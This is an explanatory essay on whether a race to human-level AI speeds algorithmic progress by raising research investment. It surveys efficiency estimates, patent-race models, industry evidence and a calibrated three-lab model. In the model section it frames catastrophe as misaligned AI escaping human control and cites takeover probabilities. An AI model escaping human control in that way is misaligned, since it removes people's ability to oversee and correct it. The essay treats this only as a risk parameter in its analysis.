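# How a race to human-level AI could speed up algorithmic progress by raising research investment

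## What a race, research investment and algorithmic progress mean here

A race to human-level AI is a competition in which developers gain a reward, or avoid a loss, by getting there before their rivals rather than at the same time. Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. According to one argument, developers who fear coming second spend more on research, the extra research leads to better ways of building AI, and human-level AI arrives sooner than it would have if nobody had gained by being first.

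That argument has three steps: rivalry raises research spending, spending raises research effort, and effort improves algorithms. Research effort (R in economists' equations) is the combined input of researchers, the computing power they use to try out ideas, and the AI systems that now do part of the work. Effort and spending can grow at different rates because the prices of these inputs change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures growth in effort as growth in research spending minus growth in input prices. Suppose a company's research budget rises by 50 percent while salaries and other input prices rise by 20 percent. Its research effort has then risen by only 25 percent (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). If a race mostly bid up the pay of the same few thousand people, it would raise spending but add little research effort.

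Companies and states can both race, but for somewhat different reasons. Companies race for commercial advantage, while states are driven more by fear of losing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge, which is one reason they think AI research may be automated before most other work. The same paper describes how a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and how that prospect could push rivals towards pre-emptive action. Ordinary competition is weaker than a race. Two firms that sell equally good AI services and split the market have good reason to do research, but they are racing only if the first to reach human-level AI would keep an advantage the other could not get.

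Authors also differ on what counts as the end of the race. Cunningham and colleagues look at the point where AI can improve technology at least as well as human researchers, at equal cost. AI could reach that point before it could do most other cognitive work, and they warn that systems might become very good at optimising AI research without improving as fast at broader economic tasks. Faster algorithmic progress therefore need not bring human-level AI forward by the same amount.

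### The comparison without a race

Saying that a race speeds up research means comparing the world with a hypothetical one in which the same developers have the same people, chips and knowledge but no reward for being first. Nobody has observed such a world, and this comparison is easy to confuse with others. A world in which one company has a monopoly lacks a race but also differs in other ways. So does a world with a common rule, meaning a limit on research speed that binds every competitor, because such a rule also deals with the dangers that developers impose on one another.

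*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of the race from that of the "hazard externality" (roughly, the risk each lab's haste puts on everyone else) in a model of three competing AI labs. With both present, each lab has a research share of 50 percent. Removing only the race lowers the share to 0.33 percent if development at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, or to 5.2 percent if that probability is 25 percent. Removing only the hazard externality lowers it to 3.1 percent in both cases. Because either change alone removes nearly all of the research, the two effects cannot simply be added up, and how much of the speed is attributed to the race depends on which is removed first.

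These figures are more an illustration of the comparison than a measurement of it. The 50 percent is an input, and the model is refitted to it each time. The tiny shares without a contest also depend on the assumption that labs see great danger in going fast. In surveys cited by the paper, AI researchers' median probabilities of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, well below both values in the model. Judging by the difference between the model's two cases, a lower probability would mean more research continued without the contest.

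Historical data alone are not enough to compare progress with and without a race. AI developers were competing to some degree when they made the progress that researchers measure, so researchers still have to subtract the progress that would have happened anyway.

### Research money and the rest of the money

The headline sums in AI mostly cover more than research. Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a fraction of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Most of that capital buys chips and data centres, which also serve paying customers. In the reference case of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. That split is a modelling assumption, but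 it gives some idea of how much a total can overstate research spending.

The boundary between research and other uses of computing power also moves. The same paper quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A developer that sees a rival catching up can therefore increase its research effort without raising new capital, by moving chips from customers to research. An outsider who watched only total investment would miss that increase. They could also mistake a large new data centre built for customers for an increase in research.

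Total investment can also bring human-level AI closer without better algorithms, since more chips allow larger training runs with existing methods. Racing may well have this effect, but it is different from the effect in the three-link chain. The next few definitions mostly serve to distinguish the two.

### Compute, effective compute and algorithmic progress

Compute means the chips used to train, test and run AI systems, and the calculations those chips perform. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets an AI system reach a given performance with less compute, or do something that no amount of compute achieved before. For the first kind, Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving that compute doubles efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic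 efficiency.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, which is one million chip-days. Its researchers then find a method that reaches the same performance with half the compute. The company can now reach that performance in 50 days, or use the full million chip-days to train a model that would have taken two million with the old method. Its effective compute has doubled, as if it had bought another 10,000 chips and kept the old method. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes the gain as though the fleet of hardware had grown.

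The two routes differ in how quickly they produce results. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once, while better hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If a race suddenly increases budgets, the effect may well appear early in algorithms.

Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in each can produce much faster growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year. Multiplying algorithmic progress of 3x a year by the 3.3x annual growth in total chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite gives about the same figure. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year instead, effective compute grows about 20x a year.

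Effective compute does not capture every kind of algorithmic progress well. If a method achieves something wholly new, no number of additional chips is equivalent to it. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is also hard to express as effective compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with much less compute, but it does not let a developer with the same compute go beyond the best model already trained.

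### How researchers measure the rate

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance, finding the models that reached it, and seeing how much less training compute the later ones needed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year. At 3x a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

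The 2024 estimate is best read as a measure of past progress. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and its data end in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements now come increasingly from post-training, the work developers do on a model after that first stage.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get past a practical obstacle: a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) usually becomes too easy within a year or two, which is too short to show a trend. They combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F, by

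C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share one training recipe, and the estimate of how fast b rises comes from the most capable models. Each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that factor is about 6.

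The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Taken separately, the generations give savings of 5x, 4x and 20x a year, and the researchers could not explain why the third figure was so much higher. They also left out models they knew to be distilled. Their central figure rises to about 9x when they follow the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

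In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deliberately measured a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Scher set a series of thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the model that reached each one with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by 16x a year for the median threshold and by nearly 60x a year in a weighted average. The measure includes distilled models, as it should, because followers do learn from leaders' models. Followers also benefit from knowing that the capability can be achieved.

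Readers of the post reasonably objected that the results were unstable, since the yearly factor for single thresholds ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. Scher reran the analysis without two models that one critic suspected of driving the results, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted the new analysis but still thought the method overstated catch-up, partly because developers tune later models to the benchmarks and because the measure leaves out the extra compute that newer "reasoning" models use when they answer.

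Newer estimates still disagree. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. Epoch AI's post gives 10x as its author's best guess for all training, including post-training, but describes the evidence behind such numbers as shoddy. Tadepalli is interested in the compute needed to run AI researchers, so he starts from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test. He pools this with three training-based estimates and gets about 2.5x a year, or 0.92 in logarithmic terms.

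| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Performance after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher (2025) | Score on a ten-benchmark index, cheapest model to reach it | 16x (median), 57x (weighted average) | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
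| Epoch AI | Capability, counting all training compute | 10x (judgement) | 2x to 50x |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Task performance, mainly the compute for running models | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

Progress at the frontier matters most in a race to build something new, and catch-up rates of 16x or 60x are the wrong measure of it. Those rates do affect how long a winner could expect to stay ahead, and therefore how much being first is worth. The data support only a rough estimate of frontier progress, at several-fold a year. A rate of 3x is reasonably well supported for pre-training up to 2023, and a higher rate is plausible since then.

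### What the measured rate contains

These rates may not measure the discovery of new methods at all. Epoch AI's post compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, two language models released nearly six years apart. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs are not that different.

Part of the answer may be that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3x more compute-efficient than the older LSTM network in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26x more in runs of 3 × 10^16. If this trend is extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size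 and training data accounts for most of the rest. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so it may be wrong. But if it is roughly right, much of the measured progress came from running a few old ideas on more chips, and extra research effort would produce less progress than the headline rates suggest.

The other candidate is better data. Epoch AI's post relies on it to explain why capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. Developers already spend billions on filtering text, generating synthetic examples and building practice environments for models, and a larger research budget can buy more of all three.

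## Why rivals spend more on research than they would together

In a patent race, several firms work towards the same invention and the first to succeed takes the reward. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, partly to find out whether rivalry makes firms spend more on research than they would if they planned it together. It does in the basic models, but economists have since described several conditions under which rivalry lowers spending, and the evidence from real industries is mixed.

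*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) analysed a race between identical firms. Each firm makes one investment at the start. When it succeeds is partly random, but a larger investment makes early success more likely. Each firm invests more than it would if the firms decided together, because its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning and it has no reason to take their loss into account.

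In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in an earlier model so that firms pay for research year by year, as they would salaries, until one of them succeeds. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) sets out both versions, and theirs is easier to work through with numbers.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms each choose a yearly success rate, e. At a rate of 0.30, the chance of success in any one week is about 0.30/52, and a firm working alone would wait 3.3 years on average (1/0.30). Research at rate e costs c·e²/2 a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. Both firms pay this until one succeeds and wins a prize W. The other gets nothing. W/c is 1.2, and the discount rate r is 0.1, so each year of delay makes the prize worth about 10 percent less.

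Firm 1's place in the race is then worth

Q₁ = (e₁W − c·e₁²/2) / (r + e₁ + e₂)

The numerator is the firm's expected yearly gain after costs. Dividing by the denominator converts this gain into a present value. The denominator includes both firms' success rates because the race ends when either firm succeeds.

Firm 1 picks the e₁ that makes Q₁ as large as possible, which leads to a simple rule:

c·e₁ = W − Q₁

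The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the gain from succeeding now, which is the prize minus the value of staying in the race. The firms are identical, so both choose the same rate, and the rule becomes 1.5e² − 1.1e − 0.12 = 0. The positive solution is e = 0.83, which gives a combined rate of 1.66 and an expected wait of 0.60 years.

Now suppose the firms act jointly, like two laboratories with one owner. Success at either laboratory ends the work at both, so the owner subtracts the value of both places from the prize:

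c·e = W − (Q₁ + Q₂)

This becomes e² + 0.1e − 0.12 = 0, and e is 0.30 at each laboratory. The expected wait is 1.67 years.

Racing therefore raises combined spending from 0.09c to 0.69c a year, or about 7.6 times, while the invention arrives only 2.8 times sooner. Spending rises more than speed because doubling the success rate is assumed to more than double its cost. Expected total spending rises less than yearly spending, from 0.15c to 0.41c, because the research ends sooner.

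The firms lose by racing. Their two places have a combined value of 0.90c when they act jointly and 0.74c when they race. Both would gain by agreeing to stay at 0.30, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. If one firm stays at 0.30, the other does best at 0.66, which raises the value of its place from 0.45c to 0.54c and cuts its rival's to 0.30c. The rival's best reply is 0.79, the first firm's best reply to that is 0.82, and the two soon settle at 0.83.

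How much racing adds depends heavily on the size of the prize. Racing brings the invention forward by a factor of 7.7 instead of 2.8 if W is ten times larger, and by only 1.4 if W is ten times smaller. With a large prize, even joint owners expect success fairly soon, so they gain little from going faster, while each racing firm could still lose the whole prize to a rival. This gives some support to the idea that a race to human-level AI, with its enormous expected prize, could be unusually intense. But the model can't be used to estimate how intense, because nobody knows W/c for AI or whether costs rise with the square of speed.

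### An earlier date and better odds

A firm in a race has two reasons to spend more on research. Spending can bring the prize sooner, and a prize today is worth more than the same prize next year. It also raises the firm's chance of winning and lowers its rival's. The first reason would apply even without competition, and joint owners of the two firms would take full account of it. The second applies only in a race, and joint owners would ignore it because shifting the odds from one firm to the other gains the firms nothing as a group.

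If the discount rate r in the example is zero, joint owners lose nothing by waiting. They save money by going more slowly, so their best rate shrinks towards zero. Racing firms would still choose a rate of 0.80, barely below the 0.83 they choose when r is 0.1, so almost all of their haste comes from the contest rather than from discounting.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides AI developers' incentives in much the same way and adds the danger of haste. A company that expects AI to earn large profits or cure diseases has a reason to move fast even without competitors, so its haste alone is poor evidence of a race.

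### What changes with more firms

If a third firm joins the example, each firm's success rate rises from 0.83 to 0.97 and the expected wait falls to about four months. In Loury's version, by contrast, each firm must commit its money at the start, so it invests less when a new rival worsens its odds of winning. Total investment still rises with the number of firms, and Loury concludes that the first success comes sooner.

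The contrast between the two versions depends partly on whether one counts total or yearly spending. Jennifer Reinganum, another early contributor to the theory, observed that in the Lee and Wilde version a firm's total spending can fall even as its yearly spending rises, because the race ends sooner. In the example here, adding a third firm raises each firm's yearly spending but lowers its expected total spending from 0.21c to 0.16c.

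Vickers also considered firms that pay both kinds of cost, buying research equipment at the outset and paying researchers until the race is over. In that case, a new entrant could make each firm spend either more or less. AI developers pay both kinds of cost, so the theory gives no firm prediction of how one developer would respond to another entrant, though its prediction about total spending is safer.

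Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz asked in 1980 whether the waste comes from firms that work too hard or from too many firms. They compared a market that any firm can enter with a planner who chooses the number of laboratories and the effort at each. If every firm ignores its own small influence on the industry's total effort, each laboratory works at the efficient intensity, but there may be too many or too few laboratories. In Loury's model, too many firms enter, because they keep entering until competition has eliminated all the profit. Some of the extra work then only repeats what others have done.

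All these models treat the firms' luck as independent. In practice, rivals often pursue the same idea, and if it fails for one, it probably fails for the others. Vickers found that as firms' luck becomes more closely linked, fewer of them take part, and research effort rises only under some conditions. AI developers that all scale up similar models seem to be at least partly in this position.

### Leaders and laggards

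In the models so far, no firm can build up a lead, because a firm's chance of success depends only on its current effort. A firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Even in Reinganum's 1981 and 1982 papers, where firms can change their effort over time, the knowledge they gain doesn't affect what they do. Effort rises over time in her model, but Vickers traced this to a finite end date and an odd assumption that firms discount their costs but not the prize. When he discounted both and moved the end date far into the future, effort became constant, as in Lee and Wilde.

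Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in a series of papers including one from 1987, modeled races in which it matters how far each firm has progressed. In an early Harris and Vickers model with no uncertainty, one firm usually gains such an advantage that its rival gives up. The leader then proceeds as though it had no rival, so competition affects spending only at the outset, if at all. Whether a lead is decisive depends partly on the distance to the finish, but a firm may need a smaller lead to make its rival give up if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently.

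When there is uncertainty, the rival that is behind usually keeps going, but with less effort. In the two-stage race that Grossman and Shapiro (1985) modelled in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, the leader does more research than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up.

The two-firm example shows the same pattern if the prize requires two discoveries in succession, each with the same costs as before:

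| Position | Success rates | Combined spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has made the first discovery | 0.42 each | 0.18c |
| One firm has made it | Leader 0.55, follower 0.30 | 0.20c |
| Both firms have made it | 0.83 each | 0.69c |

Combined spending rises about three and a half times when the follower catches up with the leader. A leader that is clearly ahead can reduce its research effort from 0.83 to 0.55, and would reduce it further, to 0.40, if the follower dropped out. Vickers reaches the same conclusion for races with more stages, in which firms compete hardest when close to each other and to the finish.

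Fast catch-up in AI makes being first worth less, but it also keeps rivals close together, and close rivals spend more.

Leaders and challengers can also behave differently because of the leader's existing business. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will outbid a challenger for a new invention, since it would lose its monopoly if the challenger won. Reinganum replied in 1983 that the result may reverse when the date of success is uncertain. An established firm already profits from the old product, and early success would partly replace that income. The challenger has no such income, so it is in more of a hurry.

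Some competitors care more about stopping a rival than about winning. In a second model by Harris and Vickers, a player gains a strategic advantage from caring only about keeping its rival from winning. They had monopolists in mind, but the description also fits a state that fears another state having advanced AI more than it wants its own.

### When the loser shares the reward

Rivalry raises spending in these models because the loser gets nothing. In many industries, though, the loser learns from the winner's product, hires its staff or sells a close imitation. A firm's research then also helps its rivals, and the firm has as little reason to consider that benefit as the harm to them when it decides how much to spend.

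Suppose the winner in the original one-discovery example gets only part of W and the loser gets the rest. As the loser's share grows, the firms do less research. When the share reaches 37.5 percent, each firm chooses 0.30, as it would if they acted jointly. A share of that size is worth exactly as much to a firm as staying in the race, so its rival's success neither harms nor helps it. If the loser's share is larger than that, rivals do less research than they would together.

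At an even split, a firm gains nothing by being first. Each firm then chooses only 0.17, because it would rather let the other pay for the work, and the expected wait is almost three years. Racing shortens the expected wait by a factor of 2.8 compared with joint planning, and by a factor of 4.9 compared with two separate firms that gain nothing from being first.

Gilbert (2006) found a similar division in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of work on competition and innovation. According to the survey, more competitive markets generally give firms a stronger incentive to innovate when the innovator has exclusive rights, and a weaker one when others may use the innovation too, though both rules have important exceptions. Gilbert found some support for these predictions in the empirical studies.

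A developer can probably keep some, but not all, of the benefit of a new AI algorithm from its rivals. Ideas leak through publications, departing staff and the outputs of released models, which weakens the incentive to fund research. But if the first developer of human-level AI could use it to widen its lead, a rival might gain very little from a method that leaked a few months late.

### The inverted U

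In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues described an inverted U in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. "Competition" here means how hard firms compete for customers with their existing products, not the number of firms in a research race.

In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on whether firms are level or one is ahead. Level firms that compete fiercely earn little, so each has much to gain by pulling ahead, and more competition makes them innovate more. A laggard that catches up, however, only becomes one of those level firms. If competition would then leave it with almost no profit, it may not try. The first effect is stronger where competition is mild, because many firms in those industries are level. The second is stronger where competition is intense, because more industries consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard.

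Vickers's model of successive patent races also suggests that more competition need not always mean more research. In the model, intense competition in the product market can make one firm more and more dominant, while milder competition can lead firms to overtake each other in turn. In AI, a price war might push evenly matched rivals to look for a better AI model while persuading a weaker developer to stop competing at the frontier. The inverted U doesn't show in advance which side of the peak an industry is on.

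### Drug companies

Textbook accounts of patent races often use two drug companies as their example. In *Racing To Invest?* (1994), the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested whether real drug companies behave that way. They used confidential records from ten large firms, covering more than 17 years. The records listed spending by individual research programme, such as drugs of one type for high blood pressure, so they could compare firms pursuing the same target.

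Cockburn described the work in a chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), published by the Office of Health Economics. Five of the firms were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. If they were racing, a firm should have spent more when its rivals did, and one firm's success should have left less for the others to find.

Cockburn and Henderson found neither pattern. The best predictor of a programme's spending was its spending in the previous year. A major discovery could make every firm spend more at once even if none were racing, so they adjusted for new scientific opportunities, partly by tracking the 100 most cited life-science papers each year. After that adjustment, little or no link with rivals' spending remained. Firms also tended to do better when their rivals did. A company whose competitors were 10 percent more productive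 than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was itself about 2 percent more productive.

The first result is weaker evidence against racing than it may seem, because firms could spend far more than they would jointly and still show almost no response to each other from year to year. In the two-firm example, once both firms have settled at 0.83, an increase of 0.10 in one firm's rate leads the other to add only 0.02. In Loury's version, the other firm cuts its rate. Cockburn adds that a firm far behind might give up, which would also weaken the correlation. In the abstract of their 1994 paper, Cockburn and Henderson accordingly reject only the more extreme forms of strategic behaviour.

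The second result is harder to reconcile with a race. If a rival's success helps a firm's own research, the winner does not take everything. Cockburn's chapter explains that drug research offers many prizes instead of one, and that several similar drugs may all be useful because patients respond differently. The study also covers only drug discovery, and firms might race harder in clinical testing, which comes later. For AI, the study suggests that rivalry has its full effect on spending only if competitors believe there is one decisive prize.

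### Disk drives

The computer disk drive industry fits the theory more closely. A firm could take customers from its competitors by storing the most data in a given area, so each firm's position was fairly clear. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more, even after he controlled for technological opportunity, access to finance and firms leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where strategic rivalry probably mattered less, such as when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants, which makes it more plausible that rivalry contributed to it.

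The result agrees with Reinganum's view of established firms and conflicts with models in which laggards give up. Igami (2013) offers one explanation, based on a model estimated for disk-drive manufacturers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms were slower to innovate than new entrants, even though they could do so more cheaply and had a strong motive to move first. Igami attributes at least 51 percent of the delay to cannibalisation, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its existing ones.

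*Is AI like disk drives*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether payoffs in AI could produce the same pattern. They might, because AI models also replace each other quickly, and a developer without a popular product has less to lose from a new one. But the technological lead in disk drives changed hands repeatedly, and a firm that missed one generation could try again with the next. If developers believe that the first human-level AI will decide the race permanently, the leader has much less reason to protect its current sales.

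### A laboratory game

Field data rarely show what a firm knew about its rival when it made a decision, but an experiment can. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they were level.

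Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player did, but it risked a setback that would wipe out the earnings of a player who won or tied. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

Both of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponent. When two players were level and one had chosen Safe in the previous round, that player's odds of now choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe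 in that round.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

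Unlike companies investing in research, players in the game also went faster by accepting risk, and speed earned them extra money instead of costing it. A player who fell behind could therefore keep racing without spending money, whereas a company that falls behind in AI must find billions for the next attempt. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how much having a rival speeds people up. It does suggest that people match a competitor's speed more readily than the drug companies matched each other's budgets, at least when they can see every move and there is only one prize.

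## How much faster competing AI developers move in calibrated models

Patent-race theory predicts that rivals hurry, but not how much faster AI developers would move. Estimating that requires a calibrated model, one whose parameters are chosen to match some picture of the AI industry. Li Gan of Texas A&M University calibrated such a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs complete in 18 months research that would take them 55 months if nobody gained by being early.

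Gan calls that interval the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, so human-level AI would probably arrive in between.

### From research to an arrival date

Each lab owns computing power K, which doubles every six months. It splits K among capabilities research (a share x), safety research (s) and customers (i). Gan fixes s at 5 percent, so each lab chooses only x. It keeps the same x for the whole period, and customers get the rest.

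Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at a speed of

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by models of capability F, and Gan assumes it grows tenfold over the period. The exponent ε is 0.5, so a lab needs four times the compute to double its pace. Gan also assumes that a lab with a research share of 50 percent finishes in 18 months. Progress accelerates so much that the lab covers the second half of the capability scale in about the last three months.

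With these numbers, the arrival time T in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 · √(0.5/x)

If a lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to research from 50 to 25 percent, the square root rises from 1 to 1.41 and the takeoff period T rises from 18 to 22.1 months, a delay of only about four months. With a fixed stock of chips, T would rise to 25.5 months. The stock keeps growing, however, which shortens the delay because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

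The same arithmetic limits how much time a lab can gain by hurrying. If it reserves 5 percent of its compute for safety, it can devote at most 95 percent to research. At that share it finishes in 14.6 months, so nearly doubling its research compute saves 3.4 months.

### The prize and the shared danger

At the end of the takeoff period, each lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. Lab n wins it with probability

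p_n = e^(−κT_n) / Σ e^(−κT_m)

where the sum runs over all the labs. The parameter κ measures how much an early arrival helps. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery, and at a very high κ the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan uses 0.075 per month, which is fairly mild. A lab that arrives a year before two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

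A catastrophe at any lab, which Gan interprets as misaligned AI escaping human control, would destroy the business and the prize for everyone. Its probability per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of using a model of capability F, and k(F) · dF/dt is the danger of training stronger models, which grows with the pace of training. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which reduces all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to danger. Over most of the calibration, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes catastrophe less likely.

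Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Each lab chooses x to maximise

e^(−H_ind) · e^(−rT_n) · (Πp_n + B)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where H_ind is the average of H across the labs. The second discounts the value of a late arrival at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month, and the third is what the lab expects to own.

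### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan defines V, the value of a month, as the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids per month of delay when labs reduce their research. Suppose one of three labs tied in the race considers arriving a month sooner. It gains 0.25 percent from the shorter wait. Its chance of the prize also rises from 33.3 to 35.0 percent. Since Gan sets Π at three times B, this raises its expected holdings from 2B to 2.05B, or 2.5 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

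The cost is extra danger, but this lab is responsible for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its haste adds V/3. It keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches 2.75 percent, when V is 8.25 percent. For any number of labs N, the condition is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB), which is one half here. Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle, because a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least that high. In the main scenario, Nr is 0.75 percent and the contest adds 7.5 percent.

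If speed does not affect who wins, κ is zero and the hurdle falls to Nr. A common rule would set one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff. The labs would then count all of the danger and none could gain on another, so the hurdle would be r, or 0.25 percent. V rises with the research share over the relevant range, so labs with a higher hurdle do more research.

| Scenario | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
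|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Comparing 18 months with 55 isolates the effect of the race, which makes the labs about three times as fast. Much of the time saved comes at low research shares. Raising the share from 0.33 to 7.7 percent saves 25 months, while raising it further to 50 percent saves only another 12.

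The effect of extra competitors depends on how Gan models the hazard. In one version, each new lab brings its own full set of chips, but the industry's hazard at a given research share stays the same, so each lab feels responsible for a smaller part of it. In another, each lab's own hazard stays fixed. Adding a fourth lab then lowers the hurdle slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 percent, and each lab does a little less research instead of much more.

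### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured κ. Gan solved for the value that makes racing labs choose the assumed 50 percent, thereby attributing to the contest any haste that the other forces cannot explain. The result is also sensitive to κ. With half the fitted value, racing labs use 8 percent and take 29.4 months, and with twice the value they reach the 95 percent limit.

Other inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group assumed three leading companies, an 18-month takeoff, and a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed, which regulation would reduce to about 40 percent. It offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13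 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent a stable choice for racing labs.

The size of the race effect depends most on the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 25 percent instead of 75, labs choose a 5.2 percent research share without a contest, and the arrival formula gives about 33 months. The race then makes them 1.8 times as fast instead of three times. If the probability is below about 12 percent, labs would choose a research share above 50 percent even with no reward for speed. A race could then save them at most 3.4 months, the difference in arrival time between a 50 and a 95 percent share.

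Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, which fall in that range. Gan reasonably replies that the model needs a higher figure because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, which the surveys don't. Still, a reader who thinks the danger is small should expect the race to speed developers up much less than the headline result suggests.

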